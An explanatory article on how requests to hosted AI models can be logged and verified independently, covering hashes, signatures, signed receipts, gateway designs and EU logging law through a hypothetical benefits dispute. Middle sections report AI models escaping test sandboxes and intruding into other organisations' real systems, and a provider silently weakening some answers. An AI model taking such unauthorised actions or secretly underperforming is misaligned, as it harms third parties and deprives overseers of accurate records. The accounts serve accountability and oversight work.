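# Independent logging and verification of requests made to AI model services

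## What a record of a request contains and who can keep it

Independent logging of AI requests means that someone other than the company under scrutiny keeps the record of what an AI model received and answered, or at least holds something that would expose a later change to that record. It is needed because most organisations that use large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, do not run them. Their software sends a request over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model, and receives an answer. Often the request passes through an application developer, another company whose product collects the user's material, puts the question to the model and displays the result. When somebody disputes an answer, the only evidence is usually a self-reported log, which the application developer or the provider wrote about its own conduct.

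Settling such a dispute requires a record from the day of the request, because the model may answer differently if asked again. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same request even with its randomness setting at zero, and that commercial models change while their version names stay the same. It compares a saved exchange to an interview transcript, since a person asked the same question two months later may also answer differently.

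Over one month, a hypothetical benefits office sends 1,040 benefit claims to a hosted model through an application developer's software, and expects one request per claim. The model checks each claim against the eligibility rules and recommends approval, rejection or a request for more documents. It recommends rejecting claim 0613 on the grounds that the file contains no proof of income. The claimant says the payslips were in the file. The office asks the developer for its log and receives 1,000 records, including one for claim 0613. Forty claims have no record.

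### From the claimant's file to the model and back

When a caseworker opens claim 0613 and presses a button that sends a request to the model, the office can record which documents it handed over, when it did so, and what later appeared on the caseworker's screen, but it cannot see the request itself.

The application developer's software writes that request. It extracts the text of the claimant's documents, adds the eligibility rules and a set of instructions, names a model, sets a maximum length for the answer and sends everything as JSON, a common text format made of named fields. If the software shortened a long file and cut the payslips from the end, it did so at this step. Only the developer can record both the file that came in and the request that went out.

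The next layer is the gateway, which forwards requests and can record them both as they arrive and as they leave. The two versions may differ. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for attaching signed evidence to the answers of AI services, lists what intermediate layers do in practice: they add defaults, rewrite prompts, insert policy instructions, redact answers, hold back an answer that should arrive piece by piece, or re-encode it. In the benefits case, a separate company runs the gateway and initially keeps no log.

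The provider receives the request last. It may add instructions, search for documents or call other tools before the model writes its answer, and only the provider knows first-hand which model ran. Baltes and colleagues distinguish an interaction log, which holds the prompts and responses an outside observer can see, from a runtime trace, which also lists each tool call with its input and output. Users of commercial services often see only the final response, not the tool calls behind it.

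The answer passes back through the same parties, and each can change it. For example, the developer's software might reduce three paragraphs of reasoning to the single word "reject".

"The text of the request" can therefore mean the claimant's file, the request the developer's software wrote, the version the gateway forwarded, or the input the model processed. Guan's scheme covers the request the client sent, which he calls the client-visible request, with an optional second value for the version the service executed. In the benefits case, the client is the developer's software, not the office, so even flawless evidence of this kind would show only whether the payslips were in the text the software sent. Checking whether they were in the file the office uploaded would require the office's own records.

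### Hashes, signatures and encrypted connections

Most methods for keeping or checking a log rest on three standard tools.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, one changed comma gives a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to find a second text that matches. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a short value that fixes a text without revealing it. If the developer gives the office the hash of a request in March and the text in June, the office can hash the text and compare the two hashes. A match shows that the June text is the one the developer committed to in March, but it doesn't show that the developer ever sent the request.

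Two JSON files that mean the same thing can have different hashes if they differ in spacing, field order or whether a number is written as 1 or 1.0. Guan deals with this by putting every request into one canonical form before hashing it.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. In logging, a receipt is a signed statement that ties one request to one answer. The signature establishes who made the statement, but the statement may still be false. Guan concedes that if the signer in his own design is malicious, the evidence proves only that this signer vouched for the link between request and answer.

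TLS is the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The server presents a certificate that shows which site it is, and the two ends agree on secret keys. Outsiders then can't read the traffic or alter it unnoticed. TLS protects only one connection at a time, so a gateway that ends one connection and opens another can read everything it passes along. Both ends also hold the same keys for the traffic, so either could make up a saved conversation afterwards. A saved session therefore can't prove to anyone else what was sent, unless a third party took some part in the connection.

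### Two designs for the fields

Standards for these records are new. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a final draft on 5 June 2026 (Smith 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). It covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards institute (*Artificial intelligence*). Two research designs give more detail about what to record.

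Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose MedLog, which takes its model from syslog, the protocol by which computers report events to a central server. One MedLog record covers one call to a model and has nine fields:

- **Header**: an identifier for the event, the time of the call, the time at which the software fetched the input, and optionally token counts and links to related calls.
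- **Model**: which model and version, with a reference to its documentation.
- **User**: at minimum the program that made the call, and where possible the person behind it.
- **Target**: whom or what the output concerns, such as a patient or an insurance claim.
- **Inputs**: the prompt and instructions, or a pointer to data too large to copy.
- **Artifacts**: intermediate material such as reasoning traces and retrieved documents.
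- **Outputs**: what the patient or clinician was meant to see.
- **Outcomes**: what happened afterwards, where anyone can find out.
- **Feedback**: ratings and comments from users.

The software builds the record from a series of messages. It sends the first when the call starts, so a call that fails halfway still leaves a record. This first message contains the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages carry the same identifier and add the rest.

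Noori and colleagues tried this in four places, and the San Diego trial is the closest to the benefits office. The hospital system there used a language model to fill in a mandatory quality report on sepsis care from patients' notes. The trial covered 60 patients over three months. The software called the model for 48 of them and produced 3,766 records, a median of 63 per patient. There were so many because the software asked the model up to 17 questions, went through the notes section by section, and took a majority vote of seven answers each time. Answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 88.4% of the time on whether the patient had severe sepsis. A log of only the winning answers would not have shown that disagreement. The record of claim 0613 could also omit disagreement if the developer's software asks several times and keeps one reply.

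The San Diego case differs from the benefits case because the hospital ran the model itself, using the openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a rented cloud server. The hospital was both application developer and provider, and it also kept the log. It didn't have to rely on another company to report which model had answered, but no outsider checked the hospital's own account.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) describes the second design, which is meant to let an organisation reconstruct what changed in a system, when, and who approved it. The audit trail therefore records training runs, deployments, configuration changes and human sign-offs as well as individual requests. Every entry contains an event identifier, a timestamp, the system and the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and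 deployment, free-form details, the hash of the previous entry, the entry's own hash and an optional signature. Linking the hashes in this way makes later edits detectable. For a model in service, the accompanying software writes one entry when a request arrives and another when the response leaves. These entries hold hashes of the two texts, the time the answer took and, optionally, a short preview. Ojewale and colleagues published a small Python library to show that the design is feasible, but they report no trial in a working organisation.

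In the payslip dispute, MedLog can hold the full request, so the office could read it. But none of MedLog's nine fields is for a signature or a hash linking each record to the previous one, so an edited record would look like any other. The audit trail would expose the edit. It would also show whether someone had changed the model's instructions the week before, which a record of one call does not show. But the trail holds only a hash of the request, which cannot be turned back into text, so the claimant could not read the request unless somebody produced the original.

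Both designs also leave open who operates the recorder. MedLog can run at a gateway that intercepts calls to the model, and the audit-trail library runs inside the software that serves the requests. If the application developer controls the gateway or that software, the log is still self-reported, even though it has better fields.

### A sample record

The record the developer hands over for claim 0613 might combine the two designs. Some of its fields follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of common field names from an open-source project for monitoring software. OpenTelemetry makes recording message text opt-in because the text is likely to contain personal data. The developer stores hashes of the texts in the log and keeps the texts in a separate database.

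| Field | Value | Where the value originates |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | evt-8c41 | Developer's software |
| Time of request | 12 March 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | Developer's clock |
| Input fetched | 12 March 2026, 13:31:40 UTC | Developer's clock |
| Caller | claims-review, for the benefits office | Developer's software |
| Target | Claim 0613 | Benefits office |
| Model requested | model-a | Developer's software |
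| Model named in the response | model-a-2026-01-15 | Provider |
| Response identifier | resp-7f31 | Provider |
| Hash of request | 5c1e…a904 | Developer's software |
| Hash of answer | e27b…03d6 | Developer's software |
| Input and output tokens | 6,212 and 184 | Provider |
| Stop reason | end_turn | Provider |
| Error | none | Developer's software |
| Hash of previous record | 91d0…7be2 | Developer's software |
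| Signature | none | |

Models process text as word fragments called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. The right-hand column offers less assurance than it appears to, because the developer's software copied the provider's values into the log and could have written anything.

### Eight things a record might prove

People who ask for a request log may want it to establish any of eight things, each of which needs its own evidence: whether a request was made, when it was made, what text it contained, what answer came back, which model produced the answer, how many tokens were used, whether the model refused, and whether the list of requests is complete.

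**Whether and when a request was made.** On its own, the sample record proves only that someone wrote it. The response identifier is the most useful field for confirming the request, because the provider could look it up if it still has its own log and is willing to open it. The recorded time is whatever the developer's clock showed or the developer typed. A hash helps establish the date only if someone else received it on a known day. Even an accurate request time can mislead. Suppose the software fetched the claimant's file at 13:31, the claimant uploaded the payslips at 13:50, and the request was sent at 14:02. The model never received the payslips, even though they were uploaded before the request. This is a reason to log both the fetch time and the request time, as MedLog does.

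**Text of the request and answer.** If the developer produces a request and an answer from its database and both match the hashes in the log, the office knows that the texts agree with the log. It does not know that the gateway forwarded the request unchanged, or that this answer belongs to this request. Genuine texts from two different calls would pass the same test, which is why receipts bind the request and answer in one signed statement. Guan notes that his signed link between request and output does not prove that the output is true, that no hidden prompt influenced it, or that any particular model produced it.

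**Which model answered.** The record contains the model name the developer requested and the one given in the response. A mismatch would be informative, but a match shows only that the labels agree. OpenTelemetry warns that even the provider name in such a record "may differ from the actual model provider", since many services accept requests in the same format and pass them on to someone else's model. A model's behaviour can also change from one month to the next under the same name, because providers alter models without renaming them.

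The count of tokens a request used normally comes from the provider, who also sends the bill. The sample response in the API documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports 2,095 input tokens for a request whose only message is "Hello, world". That number is plainly a placeholder, but a wrong count in a real log would look just the same. To check a count, the office would need the full input, including anything the provider added, and the provider's rule for splitting text into tokens.

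**Whether the model refused.** Providers mark refusals in different ways. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* describes a field in every successful response that records whether the model finished, reached a length limit, called a tool, or refused on safety grounds. A refusal therefore counts as a successful response, while an overloaded server or a rejected login produces an error without this field. A log that records both as "failed" doesn't show whether the model declined to assess a claim or never received it. The field also misses some refusals, because a model can decline in ordinary prose, and the stop reason is then end_turn, as it is after any finished answer. Claim 0613, where the model recommended rejecting the benefit, is not a refusal, so counting refusals in the log will give the wrong number of rejected claimants.

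Even if all 1,000 records are genuine, signed and accurate to the second, the list may be incomplete, because the records do not account for the other 40 claims. Checking the chain of hashes in an audit trail can show only that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log", as Ojewale and colleagues put it, because a request that the software never logged leaves no break in the chain. An invoice from the provider for 1,040 calls would support the office's count, but it would not include the text of any answer.

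Comparing the number of cases with the number of records can show that records are missing, but not why. In the San Diego study, 12 of the 60 patients had no records because the software had not called the model for them. The researchers knew this from how their system worked, but an outsider with only the log would have seen only that 12 patients were missing. Noori and colleagues list incomplete and biased capture among MedLog's limitations, because an organisation may log only high-risk work, keep only a sample, or miss staff who use a chatbot on their own phones.

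The benefits office can't tell from the 1,000 records why the other 40 are missing. The calls may have failed, and the developer's software may write a record only when an answer arrives. A log that opens its record at the start of the call, as MedLog does, would rule out this explanation. The software may also have decided some claims by a fixed rule without calling the model, or put several claims into one request. Or someone at the developer may have removed 40 records before handing over the rest.

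## When the developer's own log is not enough

The benefits office can't determine why 40 records are missing, because the company under suspicion wrote the log, stores it and decides what to hand over. That company could alter some records, withhold others, or invent records of requests it never sent. The log could also be incomplete even if nobody did anything wrong. A check that exposes one of these failures may miss the others.

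Suppose the application developer discovers that its software cut the payslips from claim 0613. It could replace the stored request with a version that contains them, so that the error appears to be the model's, and put a new hash in the log. Chaining the hashes prevents this only if somebody else holds an earlier hash, because a developer that controls the whole chain can recompute every later entry.

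A developer can mislead the office by disclosing records selectively, even if every record it hands over is genuine. It might remove the records of 40 claims on which the model gave absurd answers. The office could detect the omission only by comparing the number of records with a total from another source, such as its own list of claims.

Comparing the developer's log with the office's own list cannot detect invented entries. If the software decided 40 of 1,040 claims by a fixed rule, without calling the model, the developer could later write 40 plausible requests and answers and hand over a complete set. It could also send those 40 requests to the model in June and date them March. The response identifiers would then be real, and only the provider's own dates would reveal the backdating.

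The most common failure is probably a log that is missing records without any intent to deceive, and it is also the hardest to blame anyone for. A server crashes and an hour of records disappears, or an engineer sets the software to keep one record in ten and then leaves the company. The developer may then swear in good faith that the log is complete. An outside recorder can crash too, but if it runs on a separate machine, it will seldom lose the same hour of records as the developer's log.

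Adding better fields to the log doesn't solve these problems. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, argues that a longer and more detailed log doesn't help a reader who distrusts the company that kept it. The writer makes a tool for signed receipts and has an interest in promoting it, but the argument doesn't depend on the tool.

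### When an ordinary log is enough

Most logs are never read by anyone with a reason to distrust them. The San Diego hospital used its records to learn how often the model's repeated answers disagreed, and it had nothing to gain by falsifying them. The same is true of an engineer looking for a bug or a manager who wants to know which department spends the most on the model. Having an outsider sign these logs would add expense without giving their readers any information they need.

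An ordinary log can be enough even in a dispute if it counts against the company that kept it. If the developer's log shows that its software cut the payslips, the office can believe it without a notary. Two ordinary logs can also support each other when their keepers have opposite interests. The developer and the provider would each like to blame the other for the rejection, so if both have the same request on file, the office can be fairly confident of its text.

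An outside record of a March request has to be made in March, when nobody knows which of the 1,040 claims will end in an appeal. The office therefore has to decide in advance which types of use need one. A sensible test is whether the company that keeps the log and the person who may need it could end up on opposite sides of a dispute. They obviously could over a benefit claim, but an outside record would be a waste of money for a tool that drafts the staff newsletter. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d’Avila Garcez, 2026) similarly recommends closer oversight where the risks are greater. It proposes that each company in the supply chain answer for its own contribution and that independent auditors check claims at different points.

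### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

A developer can miss things in its own records even when it wants to find everything. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. The review began on 23 July and identified three incidents the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. The review covered 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic published the result on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Their information about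 it came from Anthropic's transcripts, which record what the models wrote and did.

For the July review, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the runs with possible internet access, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a set of runs, which Anthropic's staff came across in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, whereas the July report had dated the earliest incidents to April.

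Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic itself disclosed that it had missed the fourth incident, and there is no sign that it hid it. The case for outside scrutiny is that Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it was preparing a file for somebody else. METR did not find them, and even with an independent log, someone would still have had to search the transcripts. But an outsider with a simple list of all test runs on machines with internet access could have compared that list with the 141,006 in July. Without such a list, the claim that there were no further serious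 incidents depends on Anthropic's choice of transcripts, its list of signs, and its own model's reading of the transcripts.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of records it already had. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their makers intend. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their behaviour reckless, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. A complete log would not have prevented the first interpretation, so someone outside the company also needs to be able to read the log. Anthropic has since agreed to this. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The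 agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR had already investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI on narrower terms, which its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and left out the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

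OpenAI also selected the records. It first provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when METR asked for them. OpenAI had found them by searching for terms connected with steps of the intrusion. METR could request more data, but it could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved. On 3 August, METR proposed a broader set of records that would make it more confident it had seen everything relevant. It offered to proceed without them if its report could state the gap, and OpenAI chose that option, saying the full set would take substantial extra time.

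METR then measured the gap using a copy of messages that the agents had stored in another system during the runs. It drew 100 of these messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack. It could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in its transcripts, and a more detailed search by OpenAI raised that to six. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Because the tracing misses some matches, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%. METR had therefore based its conclusions on less than a third of the relevant activity.

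OpenAI invited METR back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time, the transcripts were chosen by a simple text search that METR could understand and check. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and attributed another six to an agent in the set. It estimated that the final collection of about 1,300 transcripts held slightly over 90% of the activity.

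The benefits office runs the same kind of test when it compares its 1,040 claims with the developer's 1,000 records. A second record, made by a different mechanism, provides a total for checking the first. The office keeps its own list, but METR received both of its records from OpenAI. METR's test could therefore catch a careless selection, but not a company that had removed entries from both records so that they matched. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary.

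METR's researchers saw the models' written reasoning in full, but OpenAI could redact anything in the public report that was not already public, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim extracts of the reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public report to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave METR free use of its models for the analysis, which METR valued at about $400,000. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Any evaluator that depends on invitations will face this problem of independence.

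OpenAI behaved well by the standard of its promises. It called METR back twice, and its own larger test confirmed how little the early selection covered. But every expansion of access was OpenAI's decision. If an outside party had held even a list of the runs and their dates, without any text, METR would have known on its first evening how small a share of the total those 80 transcripts were.

### Weaker answers that no customer could detect

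In both cases the developer had the relevant records, and the question was who could see them. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a practice that would not have appeared in any record its customers could keep.

Anthropic announced in the system card for Claude Fable 5, a 319-page document about the new model's tests and safeguards, that it would make the model less effective on some requests without telling the user. These were requests about developing advanced language models, such as designing chips to train them. Simon Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The possible methods were modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. Anthropic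 expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers protested, and within two days of the release Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard. Requests that trigger it now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and software that calls the model directly receives a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for first making the safeguard invisible, which was that a visible one takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner.

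Accounts of the original mechanism differ. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a silent switch to a less capable model, whereas the passage Willison quotes rules out any switch. New readers can't resolve this from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), because Anthropic replaced the description on 11 June. The changelog discloses the replacement, but readers who want the old wording have to rely on people who copied it before then and so kept an independent record without planning to.

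If Anthropic had never disclosed the practice, a gateway's receipt would not have exposed it. The receipt would correctly show the model's name, that the request reached Anthropic unchanged, and that the answer was the one Anthropic sent back. The weakening took place inside Anthropic's systems, where neither a gateway nor a notary who witnesses the connection can observe it. The customer's own log would contain the weak answers, but the customer could mistake a weak answer to a hard question about chip design for the limit of the model's ability.

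A recorder inside the provider's systems might have exposed the alteration directly. If the model ran in a secure enclave and the hardware signed a statement of which program, weights and instructions were in use, an altered prompt or an extra set of weights could appear as a change in that statement. Someone outside the provider would still need to know what the unaltered version looked like, and the statement would have to cover the component that made the alteration.

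An auditor testing the service from outside would have been less likely to detect the weakened answers. Only 0.03% of traffic was affected, so an auditor sampling ordinary requests at random would need about 3,300 to expect one affected request. To detect the problem, the auditor would have had to suspect the subject in advance, send many questions about it, and compare the answers with those from a version known to be unimpaired. The affected organisations, if they sent an average amount of traffic, would have received weakened answers to at least 30% of their requests.

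*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that companies can hide changes of this kind more easily than changes to a model's training, and can aim them at a political party or a single person. An auditor testing from its own account would not see an intervention aimed at someone else. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to make undisclosed changes of this sort, so that employees have grounds to report a breach, and it wants third parties to verify the pledge later. The Fable episode suggests that the verification shouldn't wait long. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude already said that the model should make clear when it was not helping to the best of its ability, yet the safeguard arguably did the opposite.

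Now that the safeguard is visible, the customer can count these refusals from an ordinary log, as long as Anthropic returns the reason every time.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act obliges companies to keep logs of some AI systems. Article 12 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, and certain AI in products covered by Annex I. These systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for which the logs must cover relevant events: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the seller monitor it after sale, and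 helping the user monitor it in operation. The purposes do not include settling a dispute between a claimant and a software company, although a log kept for the other purposes may help.

The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name (the definition is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system under its authority. In the benefits case, the application developer is the provider of the eligibility system, and the office is the deployer. The company that runs the underlying model does not take on the duties in Articles 12 and 19 merely because the developer's software calls the model.

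Article 19 requires the application developer to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs under the office's control. If six months were judged to suit the purpose, the developer could delete the record of 12 March in mid-September. The post by the maker of the receipt tool describes a hypothetical dispute eighteen months after the event, and by then both parties might lawfully have deleted their logs.

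None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them that July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to an online edition of *Article 12*. The benefits office may have until 2 August 2030. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before the EU adopted the postponement, gives that date for systems used by public authorities. A company that waits for its deadline will have no records of the years before it, so Ben, who writes for the software company Grepture, advises starting to collect records now and leaving the paperwork until later.

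Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require an independent party to hold, sign or check the logs, so an application developer could satisfy them with a database that its own staff can edit. The post about logs and evidence interprets Article 12 as a demand for records that a stranger can verify, but that is an argument about what the law should achieve, and the article itself covers only recording. Article 26 comes closest to requiring an outside copy, because it requires the system's user to keep logs too, but it has no effect where the developer controls all of them. The office could protect itself better by contract, for example by requiring the developer to send it each day's records that night. The developer could still invent or omit records before sending them, but it could not change them afterwards without contradicting the office's copy.

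The Act also would not have covered the summer's three episodes, even if its original dates had been kept. It exempts research and testing on systems before they go on the market, which covers Anthropic's pre-release evaluations. Running a hacking exercise for a research model is not an Annex III use, and a general-purpose assistant does not become high-risk because somebody asks it about chip design.

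American measures focus on incidents and model testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers write these reports from their own records, and the act doesn't require them to deposit request logs with anyone else. In the same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which developers would submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. As introduced, the bill would give the government access to information about models, but it would not create an independent custodian for records of individual requests.

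### Cost, delay and another copy of the data

Developers asked for outside records can reasonably object that somebody must pay for the recorder, that it may slow the service down, and that it creates another place from which private data can leak.

The OpenAI investigation gives some idea of what it costs to let outsiders in after an incident. METR's model use came to $400,000, or roughly $300 for each of its 1,300 transcripts. The visit was meant to last two days, but publication came four weeks after the agreement, and nine OpenAI researchers spent time answering questions. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of routine logging, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens and most of the money was spent on interpreting them. Storing a request costs far less than investigating one. But an outside log is of little use to a benefits office that doesn't budget for someone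 to read it.

Leakage is the more serious objection for the office. A full outside copy of its requests would put the incomes, addresses and perhaps illnesses of 1,040 people on another company's servers. A self-reported log can leak too, but a second copy gives thieves another target and gives more employees access. The same concern limits what developers release. Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript from its incidents and withheld the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked. A log's keeper may also face court orders to preserve records that conflict with data-protection law.

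The office can avoid much of this by giving the outsider only hashes of the texts. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes of 1,040 requests and 1,040 answers fit into about 67 kilobytes. The developer can send them after the model has answered, so the caseworker isn't delayed.

However, hashes from the developer do not protect against invented records. To learn what left the developer's servers, the outsider has to take part in the connection or sit on the route between developer and provider. In either position, the outsider can slow the traffic, interrupt it if the outsider's system fails, and read the claimants' files unless the design prevents this.

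## Logging through a gateway that signs receipts

Suppose the benefits office had paid the company that runs the gateway, from the beginning of March, to sign a receipt for every request.

When the request for claim 0613 arrives, the gateway hashes it and forwards it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. It hashes the answer on the way back. It then puts the two hashes, the time and an identifier into a short statement, signs the statement with its private key, and returns this receipt to the developer with the answer. It also sends the office a copy in case the developer loses its own.

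The receipt contains no text, so somebody still has to supply the text of the request, but the developer can no longer supply whichever version suits it. If it puts the payslips back into its stored request in June, the new text won't match the hash the gateway signed in March. If it invents 40 requests, it will have no receipts for them. It could get receipts by sending those requests through the gateway in June, but an honest gateway would date them June.

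*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) specifies a receipt of this kind. It is one company's proposal, posted as a draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but it has no official standing. The draft says a valid receipt proves only that the holder of a particular key vouched for the fields in it. The signer chooses the timestamp, so the receipt shows only that the signer wrote that time. The office has to get the gateway's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, since anyone can create a pair of keys, sign a receipt in the gateway's name and include their own public key in it.

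Chueayen's format has no field for the model's answer, which the office also needs the receipt to cover. The format records whether the gateway allowed or blocked the request, so the receipt for claim 0613 would carry the outcome "ALLOWED" even though the model recommended rejecting the claim.

### The gateway's signature and the provider's

A signature from a gateway that the developer controls adds little, because the developer could sign any record it liked. Many existing designs have this weakness. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares seven projects that issue signed receipts for the actions of AI agents, which are programs in which a model calls outside services to carry out a task. In most of the projects, the signing key belongs to the agent, its platform, or a proxy run by the company that operates the agent. One of the seven, described in the IETF draft *Acta Signed Receipts*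 (2026), puts a proxy in front of the agent's tools and signs each decision without recording the prompt. How much that signature adds depends on how independent the proxy's operator is.

Figuera proposes a rival system, Sello, in which the service that receives the call signs the receipt. That service observed the call directly and doesn't belong to the caller. In the benefits case, the provider would sign the receipt.

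The provider's signature is most useful in a dispute with the provider. If the provider later denies that its model gave an answer, the office can produce the provider's own signed statement, whereas a gateway's receipt would leave the office with the gateway's word against the provider's. In a dispute between the office and the developer, either signature is enough, because neither the gateway nor the provider gains much by helping the developer change the record of its request.

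| Event | Receipt from an independent gateway | Receipt from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The developer edits its stored request | Exposes the edit | Exposes the edit |
| The gateway changes the request before forwarding it | Doesn't expose the change | Exposes a mismatch with the request the developer sent |
| The provider denies having given the answer | Sets the gateway's word against the provider's | Settles the point, unless someone stole the key |
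| The developer sends requests around the gateway | Doesn't exist | Exists, but the developer may discard it |
| The provider uses another model or adds instructions | Doesn't expose it | Doesn't expose it |

The office could make the gateway harder to bypass by giving it, rather than the developer, the credentials for the provider's service. *ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026) describes a small program that holds the credentials for two AI models, passes messages between them and adds every turn to a transcript. It runs on the user's own computer and hashes each response before converting it to the program's own format, so the hash covers what the provider sent. Kornai has implemented only part of the system. In the benefits case, the developer could still bypass the gateway by opening a second account with the provider.

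In *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user and the provider both sign a single hash that covers all the conversations in the user's account. This stops the provider from disowning an answer and the user from passing off an edited one. *VCT* points to court cases that already rely on records of conversations. An affidavit in the criminal case *United States v. Rinderknecht* cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent, and the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* submitted complete conversations as evidence of a defective product. The authenticity of those records depended on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody had tampered with the platform's logs. In the prototype, the signatures and hashes added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of conversation.

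Few providers have a reason to sign their answers, because a customer can use a signed answer as evidence against them. According to Figuera, no service had adopted Sello by mid-2026. He suggests this might change if a regulator prescribed a receipt format under the AI Act's logging rules, if payment systems refused to pay services that issue no receipts, or if customers paid more for services that do. Until then, an office that wants signed receipts will probably have to get them from a gateway.

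### How AEX fixes a request

AEX, Guan's proposal for attaching signed evidence to AI answers, works with either signer. It adds one field, named "attestation", to the request and one to the response, and leaves everything else unchanged. If the client marks the evidence as required, a service that can't supply it should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

AEX first puts the request into canonical form using a published rule, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter. Accented letters are a common problem because one program may store the claimant's name as "Müller", while another replaces the "ü" with an equivalent numeric code. The hashes would then differ, and an honest developer would appear to have forged the record. Chueayen notes that widely used JSON software handles these letters differently by default, and requires the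 literal letter. Both designs refuse a request in which the same field name occurs twice, since programs differ in which of the two values they use.

AEX then calculates a commitment to the request:

```
request commitment =
    SHA-256( tag || canonical form of (request, binding rule, nonce) )
```

The sign || means that the two parts are joined end to end. The tag is a fixed label, "AEX-REQ-V1", which prevents anyone from passing off the hash of another object as the hash of a request. The nonce is an optional random value chosen by the client so that two identical requests give different commitments. The signer repeats the nonce in the response, so anyone with the text of the request can redo the calculation.

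The binding rule determines which parts of the request the commitment covers. Gateways often have good reasons to add something, such as a tracking number, and a commitment to every field would then fail on honest traffic. The client can choose among three modes:

- **full** covers the entire request apart from the attestation field.
- **top_level_exclude** covers everything except the fields the client names.
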